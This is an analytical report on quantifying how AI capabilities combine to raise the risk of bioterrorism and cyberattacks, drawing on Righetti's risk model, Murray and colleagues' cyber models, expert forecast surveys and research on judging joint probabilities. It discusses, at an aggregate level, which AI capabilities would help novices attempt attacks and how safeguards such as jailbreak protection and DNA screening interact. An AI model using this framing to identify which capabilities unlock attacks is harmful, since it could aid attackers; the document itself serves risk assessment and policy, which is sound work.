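The gap arises because some groups are more willing to attack than others. Righetti assumes that a capable biology PhD is ten times as likely to attempt an attack as a capable science graduate, partly because PhDs are more aware of the option and more likely to expect success. In the table's calculation, without AI, PhDs make up only 16% of capable people but would carry out 74% of attacks. AI doubles the number of capable PhDs but multiplies the number in each other group by ten or more, so most of the newly capable people come from groups that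 rarely attempt attacks.

Righetti partly offsets this by doubling willingness in the two less expert groups, reasoning that an easier attack would tempt more people. Without that doubling, the risk would rise about fourfold instead of sevenfold. Three of the model's eleven reviewers considered such an increase but found it too speculative.

Reviewers also disagreed about whether experts are more willing. Four argued that people with technical degrees are less likely to become radicalized, and two argued the opposite. If PhDs were no more willing than science graduates, the baseline risk would fall to about 0.05% and the risk with both forms of coaching to 0.92%. AI would then multiply the risk by 17 instead of seven, but it would raise the risk by nearly the same amount (0.87 percentage points instead of 0.97).

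### What each capability would do alone

Operational success stays the same in the table, even with planning help, because Righetti assumes that two changes cancel out. Planning help makes success more likely, but laboratory coaching lets less able people get this far, and they would handle the remaining obstacles less well. The scenario includes only the net result, so we can't infer from it what either capability would do by itself.

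A few extra assumptions give a rough idea. Righetti's other evidence puts operational success at about 20% for novices in general. Suppose that laboratory coaching alone lowers the rate in the two less expert groups from 26% to 20%, and that planning help multiplies it by 1.3, which restores the 26% when both are available. Suppose also that only laboratory coaching tempts more people to try. The annual risks would then be:

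- 0.16% with neither capability
- 0.17% with planning help alone
- 0.93% with laboratory coaching alone
- 1.14% with both

These figures are illustrative, not Righetti's own estimates. The additive expectation is 0.94%, so the interaction is 0.2 percentage points. Planning help adds about 0.01 points by itself but about 0.2 points once laboratory coaching is available, because far more people could then use a plan.

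The model also contains an interaction between AI and persistence. Righetti estimates that of the would-be attackers who put in a month of effort, 32% would continue for three months, 16% for six months and 8% for a year. Without AI, novices usually need a long time to succeed. In forecasts that Righetti uses, people who would persist for at least six months account for 85% of science graduates' overall chance of success. AI that made only these people more successful would raise the group's overall chance only slightly, because there are so few of them. Righetti concludes that AI would have to help novices succeed within three to six months, before most of them give up.

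### Adding virus discovery

In a second scenario, AI also helps identify a virus with the potential to cause an epidemic. Righetti represents this by raising the chance that a release becomes an epidemic from 20% to 30%, and the central estimate of deaths per epidemic from 2.5 million to 10 million. The annual risk rises only from 1.05% to 1.3%, but expected deaths rise from 14,000 to about 52,000 a year. (The headline death figures are the middle results of many simulations, so multiplying the central estimates doesn't reproduce them.)

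Virus discovery affects numbers that are the same for all attackers in the model, so by itself it should multiply the baseline of 2,000 deaths by about the same factor of 3.7, giving roughly 7,400. If the effects were additive, with the two forms of coaching treated as a single factor, all three capabilities together would give 14,000 + 7,400 − 2,000 = 19,400 deaths, little more than a third of the model's 52,000.

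Some reviewers doubted that virus discovery is a separate obstacle. One thought that AI good enough to coach the laboratory work could probably discover viruses too. Another didn't change any forecasts, because an existing virus already seemed dangerous enough. If either is right, virus discovery would add much less risk than the model implies. The median reviewer thought that the chance of an epidemic depends on who makes the virus, which would change how virus discovery combines with help for novices.

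### How much the reviewers agreed

The reviewers were six subject experts and five superforecasters (people with unusually good forecasting records). Their overall median estimate was that the two forms of coaching would raise the annual risk from 0.1% to 0.6%, and expected deaths from 2,000 to 8,000. The next table compares Righetti's figures with those of the six experts, with 90% ranges in brackets.

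| | No AI help | Both forms of coaching | Virus discovery as well |
|---|---|---|---|
| Annual risk, Righetti | 0.15% (0.02–1.4%) | 1.05% (0.15–12.8%) | 1.3% (0.17–14.6%) |
| Annual risk, median expert | 0.2% (0.01–1%) | 0.6% (0.08–4.3%) | 0.8% (0.09–7.2%) |
| Deaths a year, Righetti | 2,000 (146–35,000) | 14,000 (1,200–305,000) | 52,000 (4,000–985,000) |
| Deaths a year, median expert | 5,000 (58–237,000) | 7,000 (500–550,000) | 68,000 (3,000–1.1 million) |

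The experts' medians imply that coaching adds 2,000 deaths a year and that virus discovery then adds 61,000, compared with Righetti's figures of 12,000 and 38,000. Differences between the medians are only a rough guide, because there were six experts and each median may come from a different one. The experts had also read a draft containing Righetti's estimates, so their agreement is weaker evidence than it would otherwise be. Even so, some of them gave 90% ranges for the same number that didn't overlap.

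Much of the uncertainty in the table affects all the scenarios in the same way, so the model can indicate whether AI would raise the risk even though the scenarios' ranges overlap. If people were ten times as willing to attack as Righetti assumes, the baseline would be 1.5% and the risk with coaching about 10%. AI would still multiply the risk by about seven, but it would add almost 9 percentage points instead of 0.9. The model therefore estimates how many times AI multiplies the risk more reliably than how many percentage points it adds. Any interaction measured in percentage points is as uncertain as the baseline.

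### Nine models of cyberattacks

Cyberattacks are common enough to provide some data for a baseline. In December 2025, Murray and colleagues, many of them at the AI risk organisation SaferAI, published models of nine kinds of attack, from phishing by amateurs to espionage by states. Each model calculates an expected loss in dollars by multiplying the number of attackers, the attempts each makes in a year, the chance that an attempt succeeds and the damage from each success.

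Murray and colleagues estimate an attack's chance of success by dividing the attack into steps using MITRE ATT&CK, a standard catalogue with 14 categories of things attackers try to do. They multiply the probabilities of the required steps, each conditional on success at the previous step. Where any one of several methods would be enough, they use the formula for independent alternative routes.

The baseline numbers come from incident data, case studies and expert review. To estimate the numbers with AI, the team linked test scores to attacks by asking what each factor would be if an AI system could solve a particular test task and every easier one. The tasks came from two benchmarks. Cybench has 40 problems in the style of hacking competitions, and BountyBench has 40 real software flaws from programmes that reward people for reporting them. The best results the team used for the AI of the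 time were 55% on Cybench and 12.5% on BountyBench.

Getting these estimates from experts takes a lot of work. Murray and colleagues approached 43 cybersecurity experts, and nine took part. These experts covered only one of the nine scenarios, ransomware attacks on small businesses. The model for that scenario has ten factors and uses five levels of AI capability, so each expert had to give 50 best guesses, with a range for each, and then revise them after a group discussion. For the other eight scenarios, the team had Claude Sonnet 4.5 play five different experts, and one human expert checked the results for implausible values.

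In seven of the nine scenarios, expected losses were higher with the AI of the time than without it. Amateur phishing had the largest proportional rise. Expected losses were much higher still with AI good enough to solve the hardest tasks. The simulated experts often attributed this to bottlenecks. For attacks on large infrastructure, they thought that current AI couldn't help with the most sophisticated technical work, but that AI able to solve every benchmark task probably could.

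### Why two scenarios showed a fall

Expected losses fell in the models of state espionage and of ransomware attacks on large companies. The simulated experts argued that AI tools of the time might mislead skilled attackers or slow them down. They lowered several factors slightly, and the decreases compounded. If ten factors each fall by 5%, their product falls by 40%.

Murray and colleagues also suspect a more technical cause. The simulated experts often gave narrower and more symmetric ranges than those in the baseline. For quantities such as the number of attackers, the models use a distribution whose average is

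(lowest value + 4 × most likely value + highest value) / 6

Suppose the baseline has a most likely value of 10 and a range from 1 to 100, which gives an average of 23.5. If a simulated expert keeps the most likely value at 10 but narrows the range to between 5 and 15, the average falls to 10. If the ranges of two factors were narrowed this way, the expected loss would fall by more than 80%, even if AI made no difference to the attackers. The two falls are therefore poor evidence that AI hindered the attackers, and the same narrowing may have hidden part of the rise in other scenarios.

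The ransomware model for small businesses allows a direct comparison between human and simulated experts. Their probability estimates differed by only 6% on average, but the simulated experts' estimates of quantities were up to 70% lower. These differences also compound, so if one group's estimates of attackers, attempts and damage were each half the other's, its total would be an eighth as large. In the full model, human experts expected a much larger rise in losses than the simulated experts did, in some comparisons more than ten times as large. If the other eight scenarios have the same bias, their results are too low.

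The simulated experts were sometimes inconsistent too. For some factors, they expected AI to help less if it could solve a harder task, even though they had been told that it could also solve all the easier ones. One of the human experts gave a figure for AI-assisted attacks that was a third of the baseline, apparently without taking the baseline into account.

### What a benchmark score captures about dependence

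One source of dependence between steps is that the same AI can help with several of them. Multiplying average success rates ignores this and gives too low a figure, as in the earlier example of a model that only half of attackers could use. Making every estimate conditional on a benchmark score avoids this error because it fixes the AI capability level before the rates are multiplied.

Other sources of dependence between steps remain. Every step is likely to be easier for a skilled attacker and harder against a well-defended company. Each model reduces this dependence by specifying a type of attacker and a type of target, but small businesses still differ greatly in how well they protect themselves. The models also treat each step as a complete success or failure, though an intruder might get in but leave traces that make later steps harder.

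Neither benchmark tests the ability to deceive people, which is central to phishing. The experts had to infer it from AI's performance on technical problems. This inference may work if abilities improve together, but it would fail for a model whose developer had removed its hacking skills but not its persuasive skills.

Each factor depends on only one of the two benchmarks. If a factor depended on both, experts would need to estimate it for every pair of scores. With five levels on each benchmark, the 50 estimates in the ransomware model would become 250. *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling*, the companion paper that sets out the approach, suggests that future models could instead combine several scores into a single measure of an underlying ability.

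This simplification largely determines how the two kinds of ability interact. Some factors in the ransomware model depend on the Cybench score and others on the BountyBench score, so the model gives an expected loss for any pair of scores, including a high score on one and a low score on the other. In principle, that fills all four cells of the table. But because the model multiplies the factors, each expert's estimates imply that the effects of the two abilities multiply too. Nobody asked the experts whether AI that is good at both kinds of task would help attackers more or less than multiplying the effects implies.

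### Judgement in formal dress

Both teams accept part of the criticism that these models only make guesses look scientific. Righetti writes that any single assessment relies heavily on subjective judgement and notes that experts on nuclear terrorism have reached very different conclusions with similar models. Murray and colleagues advise against using their exact numbers to make decisions.

Splitting a judgement into parts can make it less accurate. If six estimates are each off by a factor of two in the same direction, their product is off by a factor of 64. If the errors are independent, the product is still typically off by more than a factor of five. People also tend to forget that anyone who reaches a late step has already succeeded at the earlier ones, so they set the later probabilities too low. Righetti warned reviewers about this and asked them for an overall estimate as well as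 the separate parts. One reviewer complained of losing track of their own opinion while working through the steps.

The main reply is that decisions about AI have to rely on judgement anyway, and explicit numbers make that judgement easier to criticize. Two people who disagree about whether a risk is "significant" may not know why. If they both fill in Righetti's model, they might find they agree about laboratory skills but differ by a factor of 100 on willingness. Righetti's results can also show which disagreements matter most, as with the dispute over PhDs.

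Numbers are also easier to test. *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* describes a small experiment in which the team altered three of the twelve probabilities in a cyber model, along with the reasons given for them, before sending it to an expert reviewer. The reviewer objected to all three. This shows that an expert can catch bad numbers in a field with many real attacks to learn from. It is much weaker evidence that reviewers could catch bad estimates of people's willingness to start epidemics, because they have almost nothing to compare those estimates with.

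Some predictions could eventually be tested against real events. One of the ransomware models predicts that attacks per criminal group will rise once AI can solve all of BountyBench. According to the paper, this rise should be large enough for security companies to notice. The cause would still be hard to identify, because AI and criminal tactics are both changing quickly.

The reply is a convincing defence of writing down assumptions. It gives less support to the models' estimates of interaction, which depend on the formula as well as the numbers in it. Better estimates of each factor would not reveal that two capabilities help the same people, or that one makes the other unnecessary. To find that out, experts would have to estimate the combined effect directly, or researchers would have to measure it. Righetti's reviewers could estimate it directly to a limited extent, by departing from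 the model in their overall estimates. Several did, but the model usually approximated their beliefs well.

### Combined capabilities in safety frameworks

Murray and colleagues criticize company safety frameworks for treating capabilities in isolation, as does *The Loss of Control Playbook*. In principle, setting a threshold for the harm itself avoids this problem. US aviation rules, for example, limit failures that would prevent a safe flight and landing to less than one per billion flight hours. The limit applies equally to one large fault and to a combination of small faults that would bring down an aircraft.

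The April 2025 version of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework also defines severe harm by outcome. Harm is severe if it kills or gravely injures thousands of people, or if the economic damage runs to hundreds of billions of dollars. Righetti concludes that AI with both forms of coaching would meet this definition, since the model gives 12,000 additional expected deaths a year, equivalent to about $100 billion at Righetti's figure of $8.75 million per life.

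But a definition of severe harm must also account for probability, because almost any epidemic in Righetti's model would kill thousands of people, however unlikely it was. Righetti does this by using expected deaths, so the harm attributed to one capability depends on what else AI can do. In the illustrative calculation above, planning help would add about 150 expected deaths a year on its own, but about 2,500 if AI already provided laboratory coaching. A company that assessed planning help by itself could reasonably conclude that it fell far short of severe harm, but that conclusion would be wrong once a model could also coach laboratory work.

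The EU's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice names four systemic risks: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear threats; cyber offence; loss of control; and harmful manipulation. According to *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling*, the Code emphasizes systematic modelling of potential harms. The paper argues that such modelling can capture combinations of capabilities, including cases where one capability reaches the level of concern only when another is present. A model captures only the combinations the analyst includes. For instance, manipulation could make a cyberattack more likely to succeed, so separate models of those two risks could both miss part of the danger.

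## Expert forecasts and judgements of combined risk

Forecasters who give an overall probability don't have to use a formula, so their estimates can reflect combinations of capabilities that a risk model leaves out. But it can be hard to tell what they included.

*Forecasting LLM-enabled biorisk and the efficacy of safeguards* (Williams, Righetti and colleagues, 2025) reports a survey of 46 experts in biology and biosecurity and 22 superforecasters. Respondents estimated the annual risk, in 2028, of a human-caused epidemic that kills more than 100,000 people, and then how their estimate would change in 13 scenarios where AI had reached a particular capability. The table gives some of the median expert's answers, taken from *Forecasting biosecurity risks from large language models and the efficacy of safeguards*, a summary by the Forecasting Research Institute, which ran the survey.

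| Condition | Annual risk |
|---|---|
| None | 0.3% |
| AI matches a top team of virologists on a troubleshooting test | 1.5% |
| AI enables 50% of non-experts to make influenza virus | 1.25% |
| The same, with safeguards on AI models and on DNA orders | 0.4% |

The troubleshooting test was the Virology Capabilities Test, which Zhang and colleagues also gave to novices. Several other capabilities produced rises of similar size. The superforecasters' answers were similar to the experts'.

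### Why the rises cannot be summed

If two capabilities each raise the forecast from 0.3% to 1.5%, adding both increases to the baseline gives 2.7%, and multiplying the baseline by both ratios gives 7.5%. Neither figure is a sound estimate of the risk with both capabilities, because 1.5% is not an estimate of the risk with only one capability.

The experts gave conditional forecasts, which are estimates of the risk if they learned that AI had reached a certain level. These differ from estimates of a causal effect, which is the change in risk if AI gained one ability and everything else stayed the same. A model that can match top virologists on a difficult test can probably do many other things too. Righetti notes that AI performance has been improving markedly across biology benchmarks, so a high score on one is a reason to expect high scores on others. In the scenarios, AI also reached these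 levels in early 2026, much sooner than most experts expected, which would suggest that AI was progressing faster in general.

Suppose, as an invented example, that the risk is 0.3% with neither of two capabilities, 0.5% with either one alone and 1.6% with both. Suppose also that a model with one of them has a 90% chance of having the other. Someone who learns only that a model has one of the capabilities should then put the risk at 10% × 0.5% + 90% × 1.6%, or about 1.5%, whichever capability it is.

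The capabilities are strongly super-additive. Their separate effects are only 0.2 points each, so the additive expectation is 0.7%, while the true combined risk is 1.6%. Adding the two conditional rises gives 2.7%, which makes the capabilities look sub-additive, because most of each conditional forecast comes from the chance that both are present.

One comparison in the survey fits this explanation. The median forecast was slightly lower for enabling half of all non-experts to make a virus (1.25%) than for answering troubleshooting questions well (1.5%), even though the first seems much closer to causing an epidemic. Experts may have taken the troubleshooting result as a sign of broader ability, but the difference is small and could also be noise.

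The 0.3% isn't quite p00 either, because an ordinary forecast for 2028 should already include some chance that AI gains the capability. If a forecaster gives that a 10% chance and puts the risk at 1.5% if it happens, those cases contribute 0.15 percentage points to the 0.3%. The other 0.15 points come from the 90% of cases without the capability, where the risk must be about 0.17%. A forecaster who holds both forecasts can't consistently give the capability more than a 20% chance, because the cases with it would then contribute more than 0.3 points.

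### After AI passed the test

Most participants thought AI wouldn't match the top virologists until after 2030. In April 2025, months after they answered, researchers found that OpenAI's o3 model already had. TIME reported that AI could therefore have made human-caused pandemics five times as likely as a year earlier. This inference treats a forecast conditional on a capability as an estimate of that capability's effect. It also assumes that the experts would still forecast 1.5% once they knew how the condition had been met.

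A later survey gives some reason to doubt that. Some months after the o3 result, Parry and colleagues asked 30 superforecasters, 30 biosecurity experts and 17 virologists to estimate the risk of a large human-caused outbreak in 2028. Their median was 0.3%, the same as before AI had passed the test. The survey used a slightly broader definition of an outbreak that also counted events causing $1 trillion in damage, which if anything should have raised the figure.

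These were different panels, so the comparison is weak evidence about whether anyone changed their mind. The later forecasters may have been less worried from the start, or may not have had the test result in mind. The earlier experts may also have imagined a model that could match virologists and do much else, and o3 may have lacked some of those other abilities despite doing well on the test. The Forecasting Research Institute told TIME that it planned to survey the original experts again, which would be a better check.

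### Two safeguards as a four-cell example

The two safeguards in the survey can be treated as factors that lower the risk. The first would require AI developers to keep the weights of their most capable models (the numbers that determine how a model behaves) private, and to protect the models against jailbreaking, which means tricking them into ignoring their safety rules. The second would require companies that make synthetic DNA and similar materials to screen orders and customers. In the scenario where AI enables half of non-experts to make influenza virus, the risk is 1.25% with neither safeguard (p00) and 0.4% with both (p11).

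The institute's published summary does not include the median forecasts for each safeguard alone (p10 and p01), so the interaction, 0.4 + 1.25 − (p10 + p01), can't be calculated from it. The next table shows what the interaction would be under five assumptions about these forecasts, with the two safeguards equally effective in each case.

| Assumption | Risk with one safeguard | Additive expectation | Interaction |
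|---|---|---|---|
| Each works only if the other is in place | 1.25% | 1.25% | −0.85 points |
| Their effects add | 0.83% | 0.40% | 0 |
| They are independent barriers to every route | 0.71% | 0.16% | +0.24 points |
| They are independent barriers to the added AI risk only | 0.61% | −0.03% | +0.43 points |
| Either one is enough | 0.40% | −0.45% | +0.85 points |

(A positive interaction is bad news here, because it means the pair reduces risk by less than the sum of the separate reductions.)

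In the two rows with independent barriers, an attacker who needs both AI help and synthetic DNA must get past both. In the first of these rows, each barrier lets through 57% of the risk, so together they let through 32%, which reduces the risk from 1.25% to 0.4%. Adding the two separate reductions would overstate their combined effect, because the second barrier can only stop attacks that the first has missed. In the second row, adding them would even give a risk below zero.

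However, the two halves of the AI safeguard probably interact as the first row describes. Protection against jailbreaking does little good if anyone can download the model and remove it. Keeping the weights private doesn't help much either if the model will answer anything through its normal interface. Experts could have thought each half was almost useless alone but the two together worked well.

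DNA screening has a similar structure. *How to Secure the DNA Supply Chain* (2026), from the think tank IFP, describes a model in which screening must cover enough companies, detect dangerous orders reliably and leave attackers unsure which companies screen. Failure in any one of these removes most of the benefit. In the model, raising coverage from 10% to 20% achieves almost nothing, but the benefit rises quickly once coverage passes 50–60%. IFP's target is for 80% of companies to screen.

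Uncertainty about who screens also changes the effectiveness of a given level of coverage. IFP compares this uncertainty to the effect of hidden tracking devices in cars. Thefts fell sharply in American cities that introduced the devices, although fewer than 2% of cars had one, because thieves couldn't tell which cars to avoid.

Two experts who accept that screening is mandatory could still disagree about its effect, and about how it interacts with safeguards on AI, because one imagines strict enforcement and the other a law with many gaps. AI capabilities could also weaken a safeguard directly. Righetti's definition of the planning coach includes help with getting around existing defences, so screening might help less in a world with that capability.

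The remaining effect of AI after both safeguards should be measured against a world with screening but no new AI capability, because mandatory screening would also stop some attackers who don't use AI. The summary instead compares the 0.4% risk after both safeguards with the original 0.3%, and describes the safeguards as nearly negating the increase in risk from AI. If screening cut the original risk from 0.3% to 0.2%, for example, AI would still double the risk with both safeguards in place. Measuring AI's remaining effect would require one more forecast, of the risk with screening but without the capability.

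### Novices' success and the risk of an outbreak

Parry and colleagues also asked how the results of a laboratory trial would change the forecast risk. Respondents imagined a 2026 repeat of Active Site's trial with newer models, in which AI helped novices much more than it had in 2025. If 25% of the AI group completed the core tasks, compared with 5% of the internet-only group, the median forecast for an outbreak rose from 0.3% to 0.7%. A fivefold difference in completion rates corresponded to a little over twice the forecast risk.

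The authors don't report why respondents gave these answers, so any explanation is an inference. A bottleneck wouldn't explain them. A novice who can do the laboratory work still faces other obstacles, but these lower the total risk without changing the ratio, so five times as much laboratory success would still mean five times the risk.

Dilution explains the numbers better. "Human-caused" in this survey included accidents such as laboratory leaks, and people who are already experts can also cause outbreaks. Suppose 0.2 points of the risk come from sources like these, and that every percentage point of success among novices adds 0.02 points:

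| Success in the AI group | Median forecast | 0.2 + 0.02 × success rate |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 0.3% | 0.3% |
| 25% | 0.7% | 0.7% |
| 50% | 1.3% | 1.2% |

The fit is surprisingly good, though three medians can't show that any forecaster reasoned this way. On this reading, forecasters expected the part of the risk that depends on novices to rise fivefold, from 0.1% to 0.5%, and the effect looks small only because most of the baseline risk doesn't depend on novices.

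Forecasters might also have thought that most newly capable people would never attempt an attack, as Righetti's model assumes. A third possibility is that they doubted that success in the trial would carry over to making a dangerous virus. That seems less likely to be the main reason, because most of them thought the two were strongly correlated. They thought the connection between the trial and an actual outbreak was weaker.

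Respondents may also have stayed close to their first answer, as people often do when they revise an estimate. A 25% success rate would have been a big surprise, since the median respondent, knowing the 2025 results, expected 7% in a 2026 repeat and 11% in 2030. Respondents should also have taken such a surprise as a sign of rapid progress in other AI abilities, which makes the modest rise to 0.7% harder to explain as a purely logical response.

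Virologists made the least accurate forecasts of the trial's results. Their median predictions were 30% success without AI and 40% with it, but both true rates were below 7%. Superforecasters predicted 8% and 16%. The groups were small and the differences between them were not statistically significant, but expertise in virology didn't guarantee good predictions about novices. Experts who are wrong about one measurable step may also be wrong about how it combines with steps that nobody has measured.

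In the first survey, the middle half of the forecasts of overall risk ran from 0.005% to 1%, a 200-fold range. Of the 65 people who answered again after learning the trial results, 26 lowered their forecast, 30 left it unchanged and 9 raised it, and the median fell from 0.3% to 0.2%. Their answers to the hypothetical questions were also much closer together the second time, but part of this agreement could be conformity, because respondents had by then seen each other's forecasts too.

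### How people judge joint risks

Psychologists have studied this kind of judgement since long before AI, usually with problems that have known answers. Maya Bar-Hillel (1973), in *On the Subjective Probability of Compound Events*, let people choose between bets. Most preferred a bet on drawing a red marble seven times in a row from a bag that was 90% red, which has a 48% chance, to a bet on a single draw with a 50% chance. They also preferred the single draw to a bet on getting at least one red marble in seven draws from a bag that was 10% red, which has a 52% chance. They seemed to stay too close to the probability of drawing red once from the bag, so they overestimated the chance that every draw would be red and underestimated the chance that at least one would be.

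Some people go further and judge two events together to be more likely than one of them alone. In *Extensional Versus Intuitive Reasoning*, Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman (1983) tested professional forecasters at a conference in 1982. One group estimated the chance that the United States and the Soviet Union would suspend diplomatic relations in 1983. Another estimated the chance that the Soviet Union would invade Poland and the same suspension would follow. The average estimate was 0.14% for the suspension and 0.47% for the invasion and suspension together, although the combination can't be more likely because it is one of the ways the suspension could happen. The invasion gave a reason for the suspension, which made the combination easier to believe.

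One proposed explanation, from *Linda Is Not a Bearded Lady* (Nilsson, Winman and colleagues, 2009), is that people's judgements of the probability of two events together resemble a weighted average of the separate probabilities. If this is right, someone who weighted the steps equally in the earlier two-step example would put the risk at 10% when both steps have a 10% chance, 30% when one step rises to 50%, and 50% when both do. All three estimates are too high, since the true figures are 1%, 5% and 25%. Raising either step from 10% to 50% also adds the same 20 percentage points whatever the other step's probability, so a panel that averaged in this way would report no interaction, however strong the real one was.

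People can also doubt that strong synergy exists. *Do People Believe Combined Hazards Can Present Synergistic Risks?* (Dawson, Johnson and Luke, 2013) showed participants combinations of hazards whose joint risk exceeded the sum of the separate risks, and asked whether this was possible. The larger the excess, the fewer participants believed it could happen. The participants were not experts on the hazards, and someone who understands why two factors reinforce each other may judge their combined risk better.

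The wording of a question also affects the answer. Fischhoff, Slovic and Lichtenstein (1978), in *Fault Trees*, gave people a diagram of reasons a car might not start and asked how often each was responsible. With the full diagram, people assigned about 8% of failures to "all other problems". When the researchers removed several major branches, that figure should have risen to about 47%, but rose only to 14%. Experienced mechanics made a similar mistake.

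Support theory, which Tversky and Derek Koehler published in 1994, gives a general account of such results. It holds that people judge descriptions of events, and that each description has a certain amount of support, s, which reflects how much evidence comes to mind for it. The judged probability that A is true rather than B is

s(A) / [s(A) + s(B)]

People tend to give an event a higher probability when they estimate separately each way it could happen and add the results than when they estimate it as a whole. In one study, people estimated that 58% of deaths in the United States were from natural causes. When others estimated heart disease, cancer and other natural causes separately, the answers added up to 73%.

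This could affect the AI surveys too. A question that describes a specific capability may remind forecasters of a route to an epidemic they barely considered when they estimated the baseline. Part of the rise from 0.3% to 1.5% might then reflect the reminder. If two scenarios remind forecasters of the same route, adding their rises would count the reminder's effect twice. Researchers could check for this by showing half the panel a list of possible routes before asking for the baseline.

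### Asking for all four cells

The most direct remedy is to ask each forecaster for the risk with neither capability, with each one alone and with both. When asking about one capability alone, the question has to say that the other is absent, because forecasters told only to "suppose you learn that AI can do A" may also guess whether it can do B. Wording such as "Suppose AI can do A, but developers have removed its ability to do B, and its other abilities are the same as today" should produce an estimate much closer to the separate effect of A. The question should also specify the date, the safeguards in force and who can use the model, because forecasters will otherwise make different assumptions about them.

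Some capabilities may be impossible to separate in practice. If nobody can build a model that troubleshoots experiments well but plans badly, or the reverse, the two single-capability cells describe worlds that won't occur, and forecasters may struggle to imagine them. A conditional forecast may then be more useful for predicting the risk. The four cells would still matter for deciding whether to restrict one of the abilities.

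It is important to calculate the interaction for each forecaster before taking a median. Suppose three forecasters all believe that the effects of two capabilities add:

| | Neither | A alone | B alone | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Forecaster 1 | 0.1% | 1.0% | 0.1% | 1.0% |
| Forecaster 2 | 0.1% | 0.1% | 1.0% | 1.0% |
| Forecaster 3 | 0.1% | 0.1% | 0.1% | 0.1% |
| **Median** | **0.1%** | **0.1%** | **0.1%** | **1.0%** |

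The first expert thinks only A matters, the second thinks only B does, and the third thinks neither does. Judging by the medians of their risk estimates, the two capabilities are harmless separately and dangerous together, which none of the experts believes. The median of their three interaction estimates is zero, which is correct because none of them expects an interaction.

Forecasters should also see the interaction their answers imply and have a chance to revise those answers. A forecaster whose answers imply that the risks add exactly may have a reason, such as separate routes with small probabilities, or may just have averaged. Asking which obstacles each capability removes, and whether they are the same, would help show which is the case.

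Covering every combination of the 13 capabilities in the 2025 survey would take 8,192 forecasts. Covering only the baseline, each capability alone and every pair would take 92, which is still too many for most experts. A shorter survey could concentrate on pairs that help with different required steps, such as laboratory coaching and planning, because separate estimates are most likely to understate the combined risk for those pairs.

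## Estimating each factor's part from baseline and combined rates

Sometimes an analyst knows only the baseline risk and the combined risk, and wants to estimate each factor's contribution. In the GovAI model of bioterrorism, Righetti puts the annual risk of an epidemic at 0.15% without AI help (p00) and at about 1.0% with both laboratory coaching and planning help (p11). The total rise, D, is about 0.85 percentage points.

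### How far two rates narrow the answer

Let a be the separate effect of laboratory coaching and b the separate effect of planning help. The interaction is whatever they leave unexplained:

interaction = D − a − b

If neither capability lowers the risk, with or without the other, then a and b each lie between 0 and D, so the interaction can be anything from −0.85 to +0.85 points. Every row of the table below fits the two known rates exactly.

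| Assumption | Coaching alone | Planning alone | Interaction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neither works without the other | 0.15% | 0.15% | +0.85 points |
| Equal multipliers | 0.39% | 0.39% | +0.38 points |
| Equal additive effects | 0.575% | 0.575% | 0 |
| Coaching does everything | 1.0% | 0.15% | 0 |
| Either one is enough | 1.0% | 1.0% | −0.85 points |

More precise estimates of the two known rates wouldn't help anyone choose between these rows. Only an assumption or another measurement can do that.

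If the two effects are equal and additive, each capability adds 0.425 percentage points. If they are equal and multiplicative, each capability multiplies the risk by √(1.0 / 0.15), or about 2.58. Either one alone then raises the risk from 0.15% to 0.39%, and the interaction accounts for 0.38 percentage points.

Both estimates assume a particular way that the effects combine, and both assume that the capabilities are equally powerful. The second assumption is usually harder to defend, and for some purposes it is unnecessary. If the effects multiply, the interaction is largest when the two multipliers are equal, so it must lie between 0 and 0.38 points whichever capability matters more. For example, it would be 0.35 points if coaching doubled the risk and planning help multiplied it by 3.33, but 0.08 points if coaching multiplied the risk by only 1.1 and planning help accounted for the rest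 of the increase.

Jeunen, Gilligan-Lee and colleagues (2022) studied a more general version of this problem in causal inference. In *Disentangling Causal Effects from Sets of Interventions*, they proved that experiments on several treatments at once don't in general reveal the effect of each treatment alone, even with data from before the intervention. In one of their counterexamples, the first treatment influences the second. In one version, each unit of the first treatment raises the second by two units. In another, it raises the second by only one unit, and a hidden common cause supplies the other unit. Both versions predict the same observations and the same results from a joint experiment. But if researchers set only the first treatment, to a level x, the average outcome is 2x² in the first version and x² in the second.

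Jeunen and colleagues also found that the separate effects can be worked out under certain conditions, mainly that the treatments don't influence each other and that random influences on the outcome simply add to it. But their method uses joint experiments at many combinations of levels, and the two rates here cover only "neither" and "both". AI capabilities probably also influence each other, since better reasoning could improve both coaching and planning.

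Inferring the joint effect from the separate effects has the same difficulty. *Learning Joint Interventional Effects from Single-Variable Interventions in Additive Models* (2025) gives two models that agree on the effect of each factor alone but not on their joint effect. In one model, the harm requires both factors, and in the other it requires only the second. The first factor is present whenever the second could cause harm, so changing one factor at a time can't show whether the first is necessary. To find out, researchers would have to supply the second factor while removing the first. The paper solves the problem only for additive models, but whether the effects of AI capabilities add is the point in dispute.

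### Why the shares can exceed 100%

If the two capabilities have equal multipliers, removing either one would cut the risk from 1.0% to 0.39%. This fall of 0.61 percentage points is 72% of the total rise, so the two capabilities' shares sum to 144%.

The two shares add up to more than the whole rise because part of the rise requires both capabilities. Removing either one eliminates that part, so it counts towards both shares. Each fall of about 0.61 points consists of a separate effect of 0.237 points and the interaction of 0.375 points, so adding the two falls counts the interaction twice.

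The two removal shares sum to 1 + interaction / D. The total is above 100% when the effects are super-additive and below 100% when they are sub-additive. It ranges from 200%, when neither capability has any effect alone, to zero, when either capability alone produces the full effect, so removing just one changes nothing.

If the multipliers are equal, each share is √R / (√R + 1), where R is the ratio of the combined risk to the baseline. The median expert who reviewed Righetti's model thought the two forms of coaching would raise the risk from 0.2% to 0.6%, so R is 3 and each share is 63%, for a total of 127%. The shares would stay the same if both rates were ten times as high.

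In epidemiology, the population attributable fraction is the proportion of disease cases that would not occur if exposed people had the same risk as unexposed people. Levine (2006), in *What Does the Population Attributable Fraction Mean?*, explains that these fractions usually sum to more than 100% when researchers calculate them separately for each exposure. If a heart attack required both high blood pressure and high cholesterol, preventing either would have prevented it, so it counts towards both fractions.

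*Avoidable Portion of Tobacco-Attributable Acute Care Hospital Days and Its Cost*, a Canadian study, points out that when harm has multiple causes, health authorities can also choose which to prevent. Similarly, an AI developer might find planning help much easier to block than laboratory coaching. If the two multipliers are equal, blocking either would remove 72% of the added risk, so the developer could start with the easier one. Blocking the other as well would remove the remaining 28%.

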